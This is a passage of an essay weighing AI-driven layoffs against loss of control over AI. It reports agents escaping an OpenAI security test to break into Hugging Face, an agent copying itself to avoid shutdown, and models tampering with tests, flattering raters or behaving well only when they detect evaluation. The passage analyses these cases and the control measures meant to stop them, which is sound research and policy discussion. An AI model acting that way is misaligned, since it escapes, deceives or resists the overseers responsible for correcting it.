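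In the full model, each successive task is harder to automate than the one before. The share of its workforce that a firm replaces is

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*,

where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the industry's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how fast the cost of integrating AI rises. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*. The only difference is that each firm counts a fraction of the lost sales, whereas the industry as a whole bears all of them. If AI costs 30% of the wage and integrating it into the very last task would cost a full wage, seven firms each replace 65% of their workers, when 35% would have been most profitable for them together.

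The gap grows with the number of firms and disappears under a monopoly, because a monopolist bears all the lost sales itself. It also disappears if dismissed workers recover their full income. If they move to better-paid work, firms instead automate too little, because each captures only part of the extra spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to test remedies. A universal basic income would support living standards but would not change the firm's calculation, since the firm receives its share of the extra spending whether or not it automates. A proportional tax on profits, which Schneier and Sanders favour in some form, would not change it either, because the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises profit after tax. Retraining and profit-sharing narrow the gap. A tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose, closes it in the basic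 model. In the example, the tax would be $9,000, enough to make the dismissal unprofitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that such a tax could also push automation abroad.

Much of this may not apply outside the model. Few people spend half their income on the products of their own industry, and a telephone company's staff spend far less than that on telephone calls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. But the model does not separately account for the $27,000 that the AI's suppliers receive in the example, some of which becomes other people's wages and spending. Firms in the basic version also produce as much after the layoffs as before, so the lost spending lowers prices. The model counts the fall in money incomes but not what buyers gain from those lower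 prices.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a "structural vulnerability" rather than a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-saving technology would normally raise profits. Their model gives good reason to doubt that foresight alone would stop firms from cutting too far, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so.

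### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, with David Autor and Simon Johnson, wants to redirect AI rather than stop it. They favour "pro-worker" technology, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults and completes their paperwork. The third prepares them to maintain spacecraft, a growing field in which few people have the necessary skills.

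Only technologies that create new tasks, such as the spacecraft tool, count as unambiguously pro-worker. The diagnostic tool helps junior mechanics do work that once required long experience, which may lower the pay of senior mechanics. Tools that only speed up existing work, such as an electric cable stripper for electricians, can raise or lower pay depending on how far prices fall.

One example from 2024 is a food-delivery platform in China whose couriers had to telephone customers to get into buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. Developers added a chatbot that converted between speech and text during calls. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, it closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and the rest.

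Their nine policy proposals include equal taxes on hiring and on equipment, stronger antitrust enforcement, a greater voice for workers, and protection against firms that use employees' expertise to train AI without paying for it. They would start with health care and education, where governments already pay much of the bill. Public insurance programmes covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, so officials could use those payments to favour tools that help nurses do more. Hazra and colleagues add better unemployment insurance and retraining, and doubt that slowing AI would work, because development might move elsewhere.

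The economist Joshua Gans also hopes for more equal outcomes but lacks confidence in the concept of pro-worker AI. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading a paper meant to define it. The definition is clear enough in the abstract but hard to apply in advance, because a tool's effect on the value of expertise depends on demand, prices and how managers use it. The assistant that Schneier and Sanders imagine could be pro-worker in one medical practice and lead to four doctors losing their jobs in another. Officials might find it easier to change taxes and bargaining rights than to decide which software deserves a subsidy.

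### New jobs, integration costs and rehiring

Past automation did not leave most people without work. By 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialties that had not existed in 1940, according to research by Autor and others cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. The United States had 246,000 data scientists in 2024, though official statistics did not recognise the occupation until 2018. Lower prices also benefit customers, who usually far outnumber the people dismissed. Hazra and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that they may have overemphasised permanent displacement.

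The historical record is strong evidence against permanent mass unemployment as a normal result of new technology. It is weaker evidence against lasting harm to displaced workers, because new occupations took decades to accumulate and the jobs often went to other people. New jobs can also be poor replacements. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs with easily learned skills, and automation now threatens many of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite another finding by Autor and others that displacement has intensified over the past four decades while new work has not always kept pace.

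Integrating AI into a business is expensive, which may slow adoption. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a tool meant to replace a worker must perform almost flawlessly, while one that assists a worker can be useful despite its mistakes. If checking the $27,000 system takes $4,000 of somebody's time, the firm is better off with the worker. Acemoglu acknowledges that AI is advancing in coding and mathematics, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, quotes him as saying that it still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". He added that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and that customer-service employment had barely changed.

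His remarks count against any claim that cost-cutting has already caused large harm, but are weaker evidence against future harm. Integration costs fall as suppliers improve their products and firms learn to use them, and in the layoff model lower costs lead each firm to replace more people. AI that needs some supervision may also be only just good enough to be worth buying, which is the condition under which so-so automation occurs.

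Some firms will misjudge these costs, cut staff and then have to rehire. A manager who counted the price of the software but not the customer complaints or the hours spent correcting errors may find that people were cheaper. This possibility of reversal distinguishes job cuts from a permanent loss of control, and it is a reason to doubt Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's assumption that automation is largely irreversible. How much harm rehiring undoes depends on who gets the job back, how soon and at what pay. A worker who returns after a month on her old salary has lost little, but a firm might instead fill the post a year later with someone cheaper. Where the AI system works well and costs less, as in the example of the telephone company, managers would have no reason to rehire.

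## The case that loss of control is unlikely

The simplest reason for thinking that loss of control is the less likely harm is that several things would have to go wrong for AI systems to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and people could intervene at each point, whereas a manager can dismiss staff with one decision. Other sceptics base their case on how organisations adopt technology, or on the kind of AI that laboratories are building.

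### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out in detail the conditions for a catastrophe. He wrote to explain why he was worried, though sceptics also cite his chain of conditions. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or hacking. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

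| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
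| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. Firms would have commercial and legal reasons to avoid systems that might turn on them, and ordinary tests should expose many faults. But a system might behave well only until its makers released it, or a firm might knowingly release a risky one because rivals were doing the same. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to give warning first, so a trillion-dollar disaster would mean people had not responded properly. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from ending human power.

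Modest disagreements about the probabilities change the result considerably. Raising each of the first five by ten points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives just under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

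The 5% also covers a narrower outcome than loss of control that does large and lasting harm. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance that AI systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. That damage threshold is about 700 times the $1.4 billion at which bounded loss of control begins for Stix and colleagues. A figure closer to 13.5% than to 5% is therefore more suitable for comparing loss of control with mass layoffs.

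The most direct argument that loss of control is unlikely is that nobody can build AI capable enough to cause it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make AI that is far too capable for people to control, or whether it is possible. He writes that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough, and that the prediction that models will program ever better versions of themselves recycles an idea from the 1960s.

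If Newport is right, a sudden takeover by one vastly superior system is unlikely. But Carlsmith's first premise requires less than that, because a system only has to beat the best people at some tasks that bring power. By late 2026 AI had nearly done so in hacking. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes this as the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework. The companies' rush to build agents supports the second premise. If the first two premises are set at 100% and the others are unchanged, multiplying the probabilities gives about 10%.

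### Whether long chains mislead

Splitting an event into many steps can bias the estimate of its probability downward. Carlsmith discusses this objection and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who named it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The bias arises partly because people hesitate to be nearly certain of anything. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a ten-step scenario at most about a 35% chance and a twenty-step scenario at most about 12%, however likely each step is.

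People can also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and there are three safeguards. Each fails 90% of the time if control is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Before anyone knows which is true, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those three chances gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three fail is 36.5%, because the first failure is a sign that control is hard, which makes the next failure more likely.

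Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. He again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so his figure is a lower bound. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests one way this could happen, because those agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests and his fourth premise covers only deployed systems. He defended the method on the grounds that people who make a single overall guess can overlook how many conditions an event requires.

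A manager can lay off workers with one decision, but large and lasting harm from layoffs depends on a chain of conditions, too. With invented probabilities of 80% for sufficiently capable AI, 80% for wide adoption, 50% for too little good new work and 60% for inadequate help from governments, the product would be 19%. A fair comparison therefore sets this chain against the one for loss of control. Cost-cutting still has precedents, whereas no AI system has ever done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That is a good reason to give loss of control the lower probability, but not to treat it as negligible.

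### AI as normal technology

Even if dangerous AI systems exist, organisations may be able to control them much as they control other dangerous equipment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

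On this view, organisations adopt new technology slowly, which gives them time to find its faults, and ordinary safeguards limit what any one system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI agent in an accounts department might have the skill to move a million dollars abroad, but if the bank requires a manager's signature for any payment above $10,000, the agent cannot do it alone. A more capable agent would face the same rule, although it might be better at deceiving the manager.

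In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that *AI as Normal Technology* jumps from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is normal. Gradual adoption gives people time to adapt, but it does not guarantee that safeguards designed for older technology will work on AI.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed its "jaggedness", its tendency to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

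Their mistake about testing is the most serious for the argument, because slow adoption cannot protect people from agents that escape before any customer has bought them. Capability also turns into power unusually easily in hacking, because an agent with internet access needs only a software weakness to get into a system that the agent's makers never meant it to use.

Kapoor and Narayanan think much of their view has held up. They say the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the rogue agents were discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind. But agents that hid their traces well would have been less likely to be discovered, so the known cases may make the risk look smaller than it is. Warnings also reduce the danger only if companies act on them.

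To prevent further incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan would invest more in control, such as restricting what agents can access, than in alignment, which aims to make agents' goals match human intentions. They believe known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they do not consider the problem of controlling more capable agents solved. Solving it will take new research, usable tools and organisational changes to ensure that companies adopt them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. In 2025 they thought people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs. They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest enough, so their optimism is partly a forecast of how those organisations will behave.

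In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the institute, blames the incident on the "sidelining" of "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She adds that describing the models as autonomous helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products seem extremely powerful.

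If she is right, the accident was easy to prevent but still happened at one of the leading AI companies. A safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 escapes will stop only about half of them if firms use it half the time. The Uber test car described earlier had a working emergency brake, but its engineers had switched it off. Ordinary safeguards can greatly reduce the probability of losing control, but only to the extent that firms use them.

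Slow adoption is also a poor reason to judge loss of control less likely than job cuts. A firm that hesitates to give an AI agent its passwords will probably hesitate to replace its staff with one, so slow adoption makes both harms less likely. It may even reduce the threat to jobs more, since AI can't replace workers until firms adopt it, while an agent can escape from a laboratory before any firm uses it.

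### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu's reasons for discounting loss of control have changed since 2021, when he wrote that AI's capabilities did not "involve anything close to true reasoning". He told readers then to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focus on the harms AI was already causing. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* compared this to dismissing the risk of future famines because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes.

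By August 2026 he no longer thought AI was so limited. He told Lichtenberg that anyone who still considered it a "stochastic parrot", a machine that produces plausible phrases without understanding them, must have their "head in the sand". He therefore needed a new reason to doubt that humans would lose control of AI.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (September 2026), Acemoglu argued that the laboratories may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He discusses the Hugging Face incident in the essay's Norwegian translation, *Vi har bygget en motor* (Agenda Magasin, 2026). He thinks most people imagine a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from its inferior driver, whereas he imagines a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes.

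Acemoglu thinks models cheat, obscure what they have done and flatter their users because of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for achieving a high score. The scores measure narrow things such as user satisfaction and completed tasks. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, for example, it can earn the reward by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. Acemoglu compares these scores with the narrow targets that made social media harmful.

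He also suspects that the damage spreads. Laboratories train one general model to do programming, legal work and advanced mathematics, rather than a separate tool for each. Every round of training adjusts the whole model, so improving it in one area may make it behave unpredictably in others. He fears the result is "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. He acknowledges that nobody can be certain, because the models are complex and opaque.

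This is a plausible account of why AI systems misbehave, but it gives little reason to think that they will stay under control. The website agent described at the start, which copied itself to avoid a shutdown, fits this account. It had no will of its own and was pursuing a badly chosen target, yet the engineers could not stop it. Acemoglu sees no convincing sign that models will escape human control if laboratories train and monitor them better, but that leaves open what will happen if the laboratories don't.

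In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that the recent cases are examples of "super AND distorted intelligence". He points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal at the expense of everything else. Such a machine would be dangerous because it was both very capable and badly directed, and Gans notes that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about this combination.

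A program does not need to be intelligent to get out of control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a small self-copying program that worked better than he intended. Within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*). Some institutions disconnected from the network for days.

Brittleness could still make the worst outcomes less likely. To take power permanently, AI systems would have to sustain a long campaign against people trying to stop them, and systems that often malfunctioned would probably make mistakes that gave them away. But Acemoglu also expects malfunctions to become more common as people rely on AI for more. If he is right, permanent loss of control may be less likely than many researchers fear, even as smaller failures, some very expensive, become more common.

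Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in developing countries. Gans agrees that this matters, because a person always chooses the objective a model is trained to pursue. These differing interests help explain the harm from cost-cutting, where an AI system can do exactly what an employer wants at its workers' expense, but whether the employer could switch the system off is a separate question.

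### Restricting use or managing harm afterwards

Acemoglu believes that whether AI is described as faulty or as having a will of its own should affect policy. According to Gans, he favours "walls on use", which would confine AI to safe domains and treat it somewhat like a pathogen made in a laboratory. But this remedy makes sense under either description, just as a car should be kept off the road whether it has faulty brakes or a will of its own.

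Gans argues that such walls would hinder experimentation by limiting it to a few organisations. He thinks most people would never have been able to use AI if governments or the industry had built such walls earlier. He acknowledges a personal interest, since a strict regime would probably have blocked a start-up he is involved with. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, and is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

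The Morris worm gives Gans some support, because it did limited damage and prompted computer experts to set up a dedicated emergency response team. But his own research suggests that his approach will not always work. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of a study he wrote for the journal, reports that he argues against slowing AI when its harms are hard to assess without real use, such as whether it will replace workers. That argument is much weaker if nobody can withdraw the technology or repair the damage later.

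Dealing with harm after it happens is a better approach to cost-cutting than to loss of control, because firms can sometimes rehire and governments can compensate people who lose out. After a serious loss of control, people might be unable to use what they had learned.

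## The case for putting loss of control first

A parliament that sets unemployment benefit too low can raise it the next year, but if AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Someone can therefore agree that cost-cutting is the more likely harm and still want governments to deal with loss of control first.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, holds roughly this view. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he said that the future was uncertain and debated but that the severity of the risks was extraordinary. He compared AI development to a car speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson on board. A driver in fog slows down without working out the odds of an obstacle, because arriving late is a small loss compared with a fatal crash. Slowing AI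 could do more harm than a late arrival, since some patients might die waiting for medicines that AI would have helped discover, but humanity would survive the delay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more confident of disaster. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which both men helped to write as an introduction to the argument, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. People that confident reject the judgement that loss of control is the less likely harm. The argument from severity does not depend on their confidence, so doubts about their prediction do not refute it.

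### Why a trained system might resist control

The argument needs a reason to think AI systems could turn against human control. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the danger to how developers train their models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, using a large fraction of everything people have digitised. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, to teach the model to reason, complete tasks with software tools and behave in ways that human raters approve of. Acemoglu also blames reinforcement learning for models' cheating.

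The scoring stops when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that it acts as if pursuing whatever its training rewarded, as people say a plant seeks sunlight. His argument does not require the system to have feelings or human-like intentions.

A score is a stand-in for what developers want, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. It scored the same in training as it would have if it had learned to look for coins, and only a level with the coin somewhere else would have exposed the difference.

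More capable systems can find more of these unintended routes because they are better at searching through possible actions. Developers can retrain a model each time they catch it exploiting a flaw in the scoring. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which gathers many examples of this behaviour, warns that such retraining cannot reliably stop a model from exploiting flaws nobody has foreseen. Training a model on human approval has the same weakness, since the model can earn approval by flattering or deceiving its raters.

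Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models had learned to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they instilled contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They report that existing models can be honest or dishonest depending on which the grader rewards, whatever their developers intended. This reward-seeking tended to increase during a production model's training run. The result supports the first part of Bengio's account, though adjusting honesty to earn a reward falls far short of seizing power.

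The remaining step is that the same things are useful for reaching many different goals. An AI system that sells insurance and one that proves theorems have unrelated goals, but both could do more with extra computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Researchers call aims such as gaining computing power and staying switched on instrumental goals. Nobody has to program a system to protect itself, just as nobody told the website agent described at the start to copy itself to other machines. Bengio adds that imitation may strengthen this tendency, because the human writing in the training data is full of people trying to survive and to control their circumstances.

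This reasoning shows that power would be useful to a system, but training may still make the system very unlikely to seek it. Developers can penalise attempts to gain access without permission, and most tasks are easier to finish by ordinary means. However, a system's incentives may change as it becomes more capable. A system that would certainly fail to escape gains nothing by trying, so years of good behaviour from weak systems are limited evidence about strong ones.

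There may also be little time between the two. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it suits training by trial and error much better than diplomacy, where progress would probably be slower. Hacking is closer to Go, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded.

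### Whether developers would notice in time

Testing should reveal a dangerous system before release, unless the system behaves differently during tests. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI argues that models are becoming so good at recognising their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them. Similarly, a restaurant owner who knows the date of every hygiene inspection can pass them all and leave the kitchen filthy the rest of the year. The researcher concedes that language models still need extraordinary amounts of data to become competent and learn only superficially after training. These limitations used to reassure him, but he no longer thinks they reduce the risk much.

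He also thinks developing AI more slowly will not be enough by itself, because extra months of testing give little protection if a model can tell it is being tested. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to find other ways of examining models, such as reading their internal workings.

Developers might also notice a problem and carry on. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. This problem has the same structure as the layoff trap. A laboratory that delays a model for six months of safety work loses customers to its rivals, while the whole world benefits from the lower risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for all the AI companies, which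 can either slow down and fall behind or press on and risk a loss of control.

Bengio does not accept this as an excuse. He told the Security Council that the companies had chosen to race and could slow down, but he did not expect them to do so voluntarily. He proposed that governments license the most advanced AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it as well as before releasing it. A safety check before training is unusual, and it makes sense only if a system can do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

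### The warnings of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning over the danger of extinction. He was alarmed by AI that improves itself, and wrote that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. He considered his colleagues' safety work inadequate to the commercial pressure around it, though not a sham, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

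Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

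According to The State of AI, Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low and was concerned about future systems that can improve themselves. Most headlines left this out, though the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported both points in *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila* (2026). His 10% is therefore a forecast about what companies will build and whether they will learn to control it in time. Someone who expects progress to stall, or governments to ban self-improving systems, could share his fears about such systems and still give a much lower estimate.

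Other insiders made similar statements. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment. He added that in that case "most people could die", a weaker claim than certain extinction (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

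In October, Bengio (2026) used *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to appeal directly to researchers at the leading laboratories. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has his own interest in this, since LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, needs researchers. The same month, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

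Critics suspected that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were, but this is hard to believe of Coxon and Hubinger. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his shares in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, quotes one from a 2022 talk, when Anthropic had no product to advertise.

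Sincere warnings can still be inaccurate. Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take extinction risk seriously, so their agreement partly reflects whom the company hired. Similarly, the senior staff Marks mentions may be more worried because they know more about unreleased models, or because the company's founders and earliest employees were the most worried to begin with. The insiders' knowledge is a good reason to investigate their claims, though not to accept their figures without checking them.

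### An illustrative comparison

A comparison with invented numbers shows how severity can outweigh likelihood. Suppose there is an 80% chance that firms' use of AI cuts the incomes of 100 million workers for ten years, and that each of those years is as bad for a worker as losing a fifth of a year of life. Each worker then loses the equivalent of two years of life, and together they lose 200 million. At an 80% chance, the expected harm is 160 million years of life.

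Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI systems escape control and kill all 8 billion people, who would otherwise have lived for another 40 years on average. Their deaths would mean a loss of 320 billion years of life, so the expected loss is 3.2 billion years. On these figures, extinction is 80 times less likely than the loss of incomes, but its expected harm is 20 times as large. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, its expected harm is still twice that of the loss of incomes.

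The second result is fragile, because the two harms are equal at 0.1% if a year of lost income is twice as bad as the example assumes. The first is much sturdier, since someone would have to raise the estimate of harm to workers twentyfold to overturn it.

The best way to spend money depends on how easily each harm can be reduced, as well as on the expected harm. Suppose a government could reduce the harm to workers by a tenth if it spent $10 billion on retraining and insurance against lost wages, but would reduce the extinction risk by only a hundredth, for example from 1% to 0.99%, if it spent the same amount on research and inspections to keep AI under control.

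| Harm | Chance | Expected harm, in years of life | Share that $10 billion removes | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost incomes | 80% | 160 million | one tenth | 16 million |
| Extinction | 1% | 3.2 billion | one hundredth | 32 million |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 320 million | one hundredth | 3.2 million |

If the chance of extinction is 1%, the government saves twice as many years of life by spending the $10 billion on control as by spending it on workers. If the chance is 0.1%, spending it on workers does five times as much good, even though extinction still has the larger expected harm. The ranking also depends on how well the spending works. To match the benefit to workers, spending on control has to remove at least 1/200 of a 1% risk or 1/20 of a 0.1% risk.

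The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a shorter calculation of this kind. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, his colleague Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if these mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

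That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 1%, the mathematicians would then have to remove a tenth of it, which would be hard for a new institute. Removing a thousandth of the risk would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, which is still an excellent result for a small group but only a hundredth of the original figure. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects that an international treaty to slow AI development would have a far bigger effect than mathematics, especially in the short term.

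### Can a guess carry so much weight?

The comparison depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that people hear "10%" from a person with Hubinger's job title and take it for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Even one person's figures can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton calling 10% over 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and saying on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. In the example above, a fivefold difference can change where the money should go. At a 1% chance of extinction, the $10 billion does more good if spent on control, but at 0.2% it does more good if spent on workers, and nobody can use the available evidence to reliably tell those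 two chances apart.

A related objection is that anyone could use the same method to claim a government's whole budget by describing a terrible enough disaster. Techdirt filed Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article on the researchers' warnings, under the joke heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". The heading refers to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven made it rational to believe in God. The example above counts only people alive today. If it included everyone who might live over the next million years, with the population staying at 8 billion, extinction would have the larger expected harm even at a probability of one in ten million, and evidence about AI would hardly matter.

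Most people who put loss of control first have a good answer to the charge of Pascal's reasoning, because they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Hubinger's estimate is more than one in ten, and Carlsmith's chain of premises gave about one in twenty. Nobody calls it Pascal's reasoning when people insure against much less likely events. People who put loss of control first can also describe a mechanism, parts of which researchers can test, whereas someone who invents a disaster to win an argument has only the story. The answer fails for anyone who thinks the risk is one in a million but would still put it first for the sake of future generations.

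A government that declines to estimate the risk and spends nothing on controlling AI is still acting as though the risk were close to zero, and it has no better measurement to support that than Hubinger has for his 10%. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and he sees such ignorance as a reason for more people to study the question. Research that would show whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.01% is worth funding whichever figure one currently finds more plausible.

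The severity argument is weakest on how far a given effort would lower the risk. Economists can study how retraining programmes have affected people's earnings, but nobody can yet say whether $10 billion of safety research would remove a tenth of the extinction risk or a ten-thousandth. Some efforts may have increased the risk. People who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety founded Anthropic, which then became one of the strongest competitors in the race that Coxon and Benton describe. This uncertainty favours measures whose effect is easier to foresee, such as requiring companies to report incidents. It also gives some support to Bengio's call for a slower pace, which might lower both risks, since workers would also have more time to adapt.

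### Present harm and permanent harm

Some critics would put harm to workers first because it is already happening. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered Acemoglu's 2021 version of this argument by pointing out that present harms are no evidence against future ones. He also checked Acemoglu's evidence for present harm. One study, which Acemoglu co-wrote, found that firms exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs but detected no effect on employment in whole occupations or industries.

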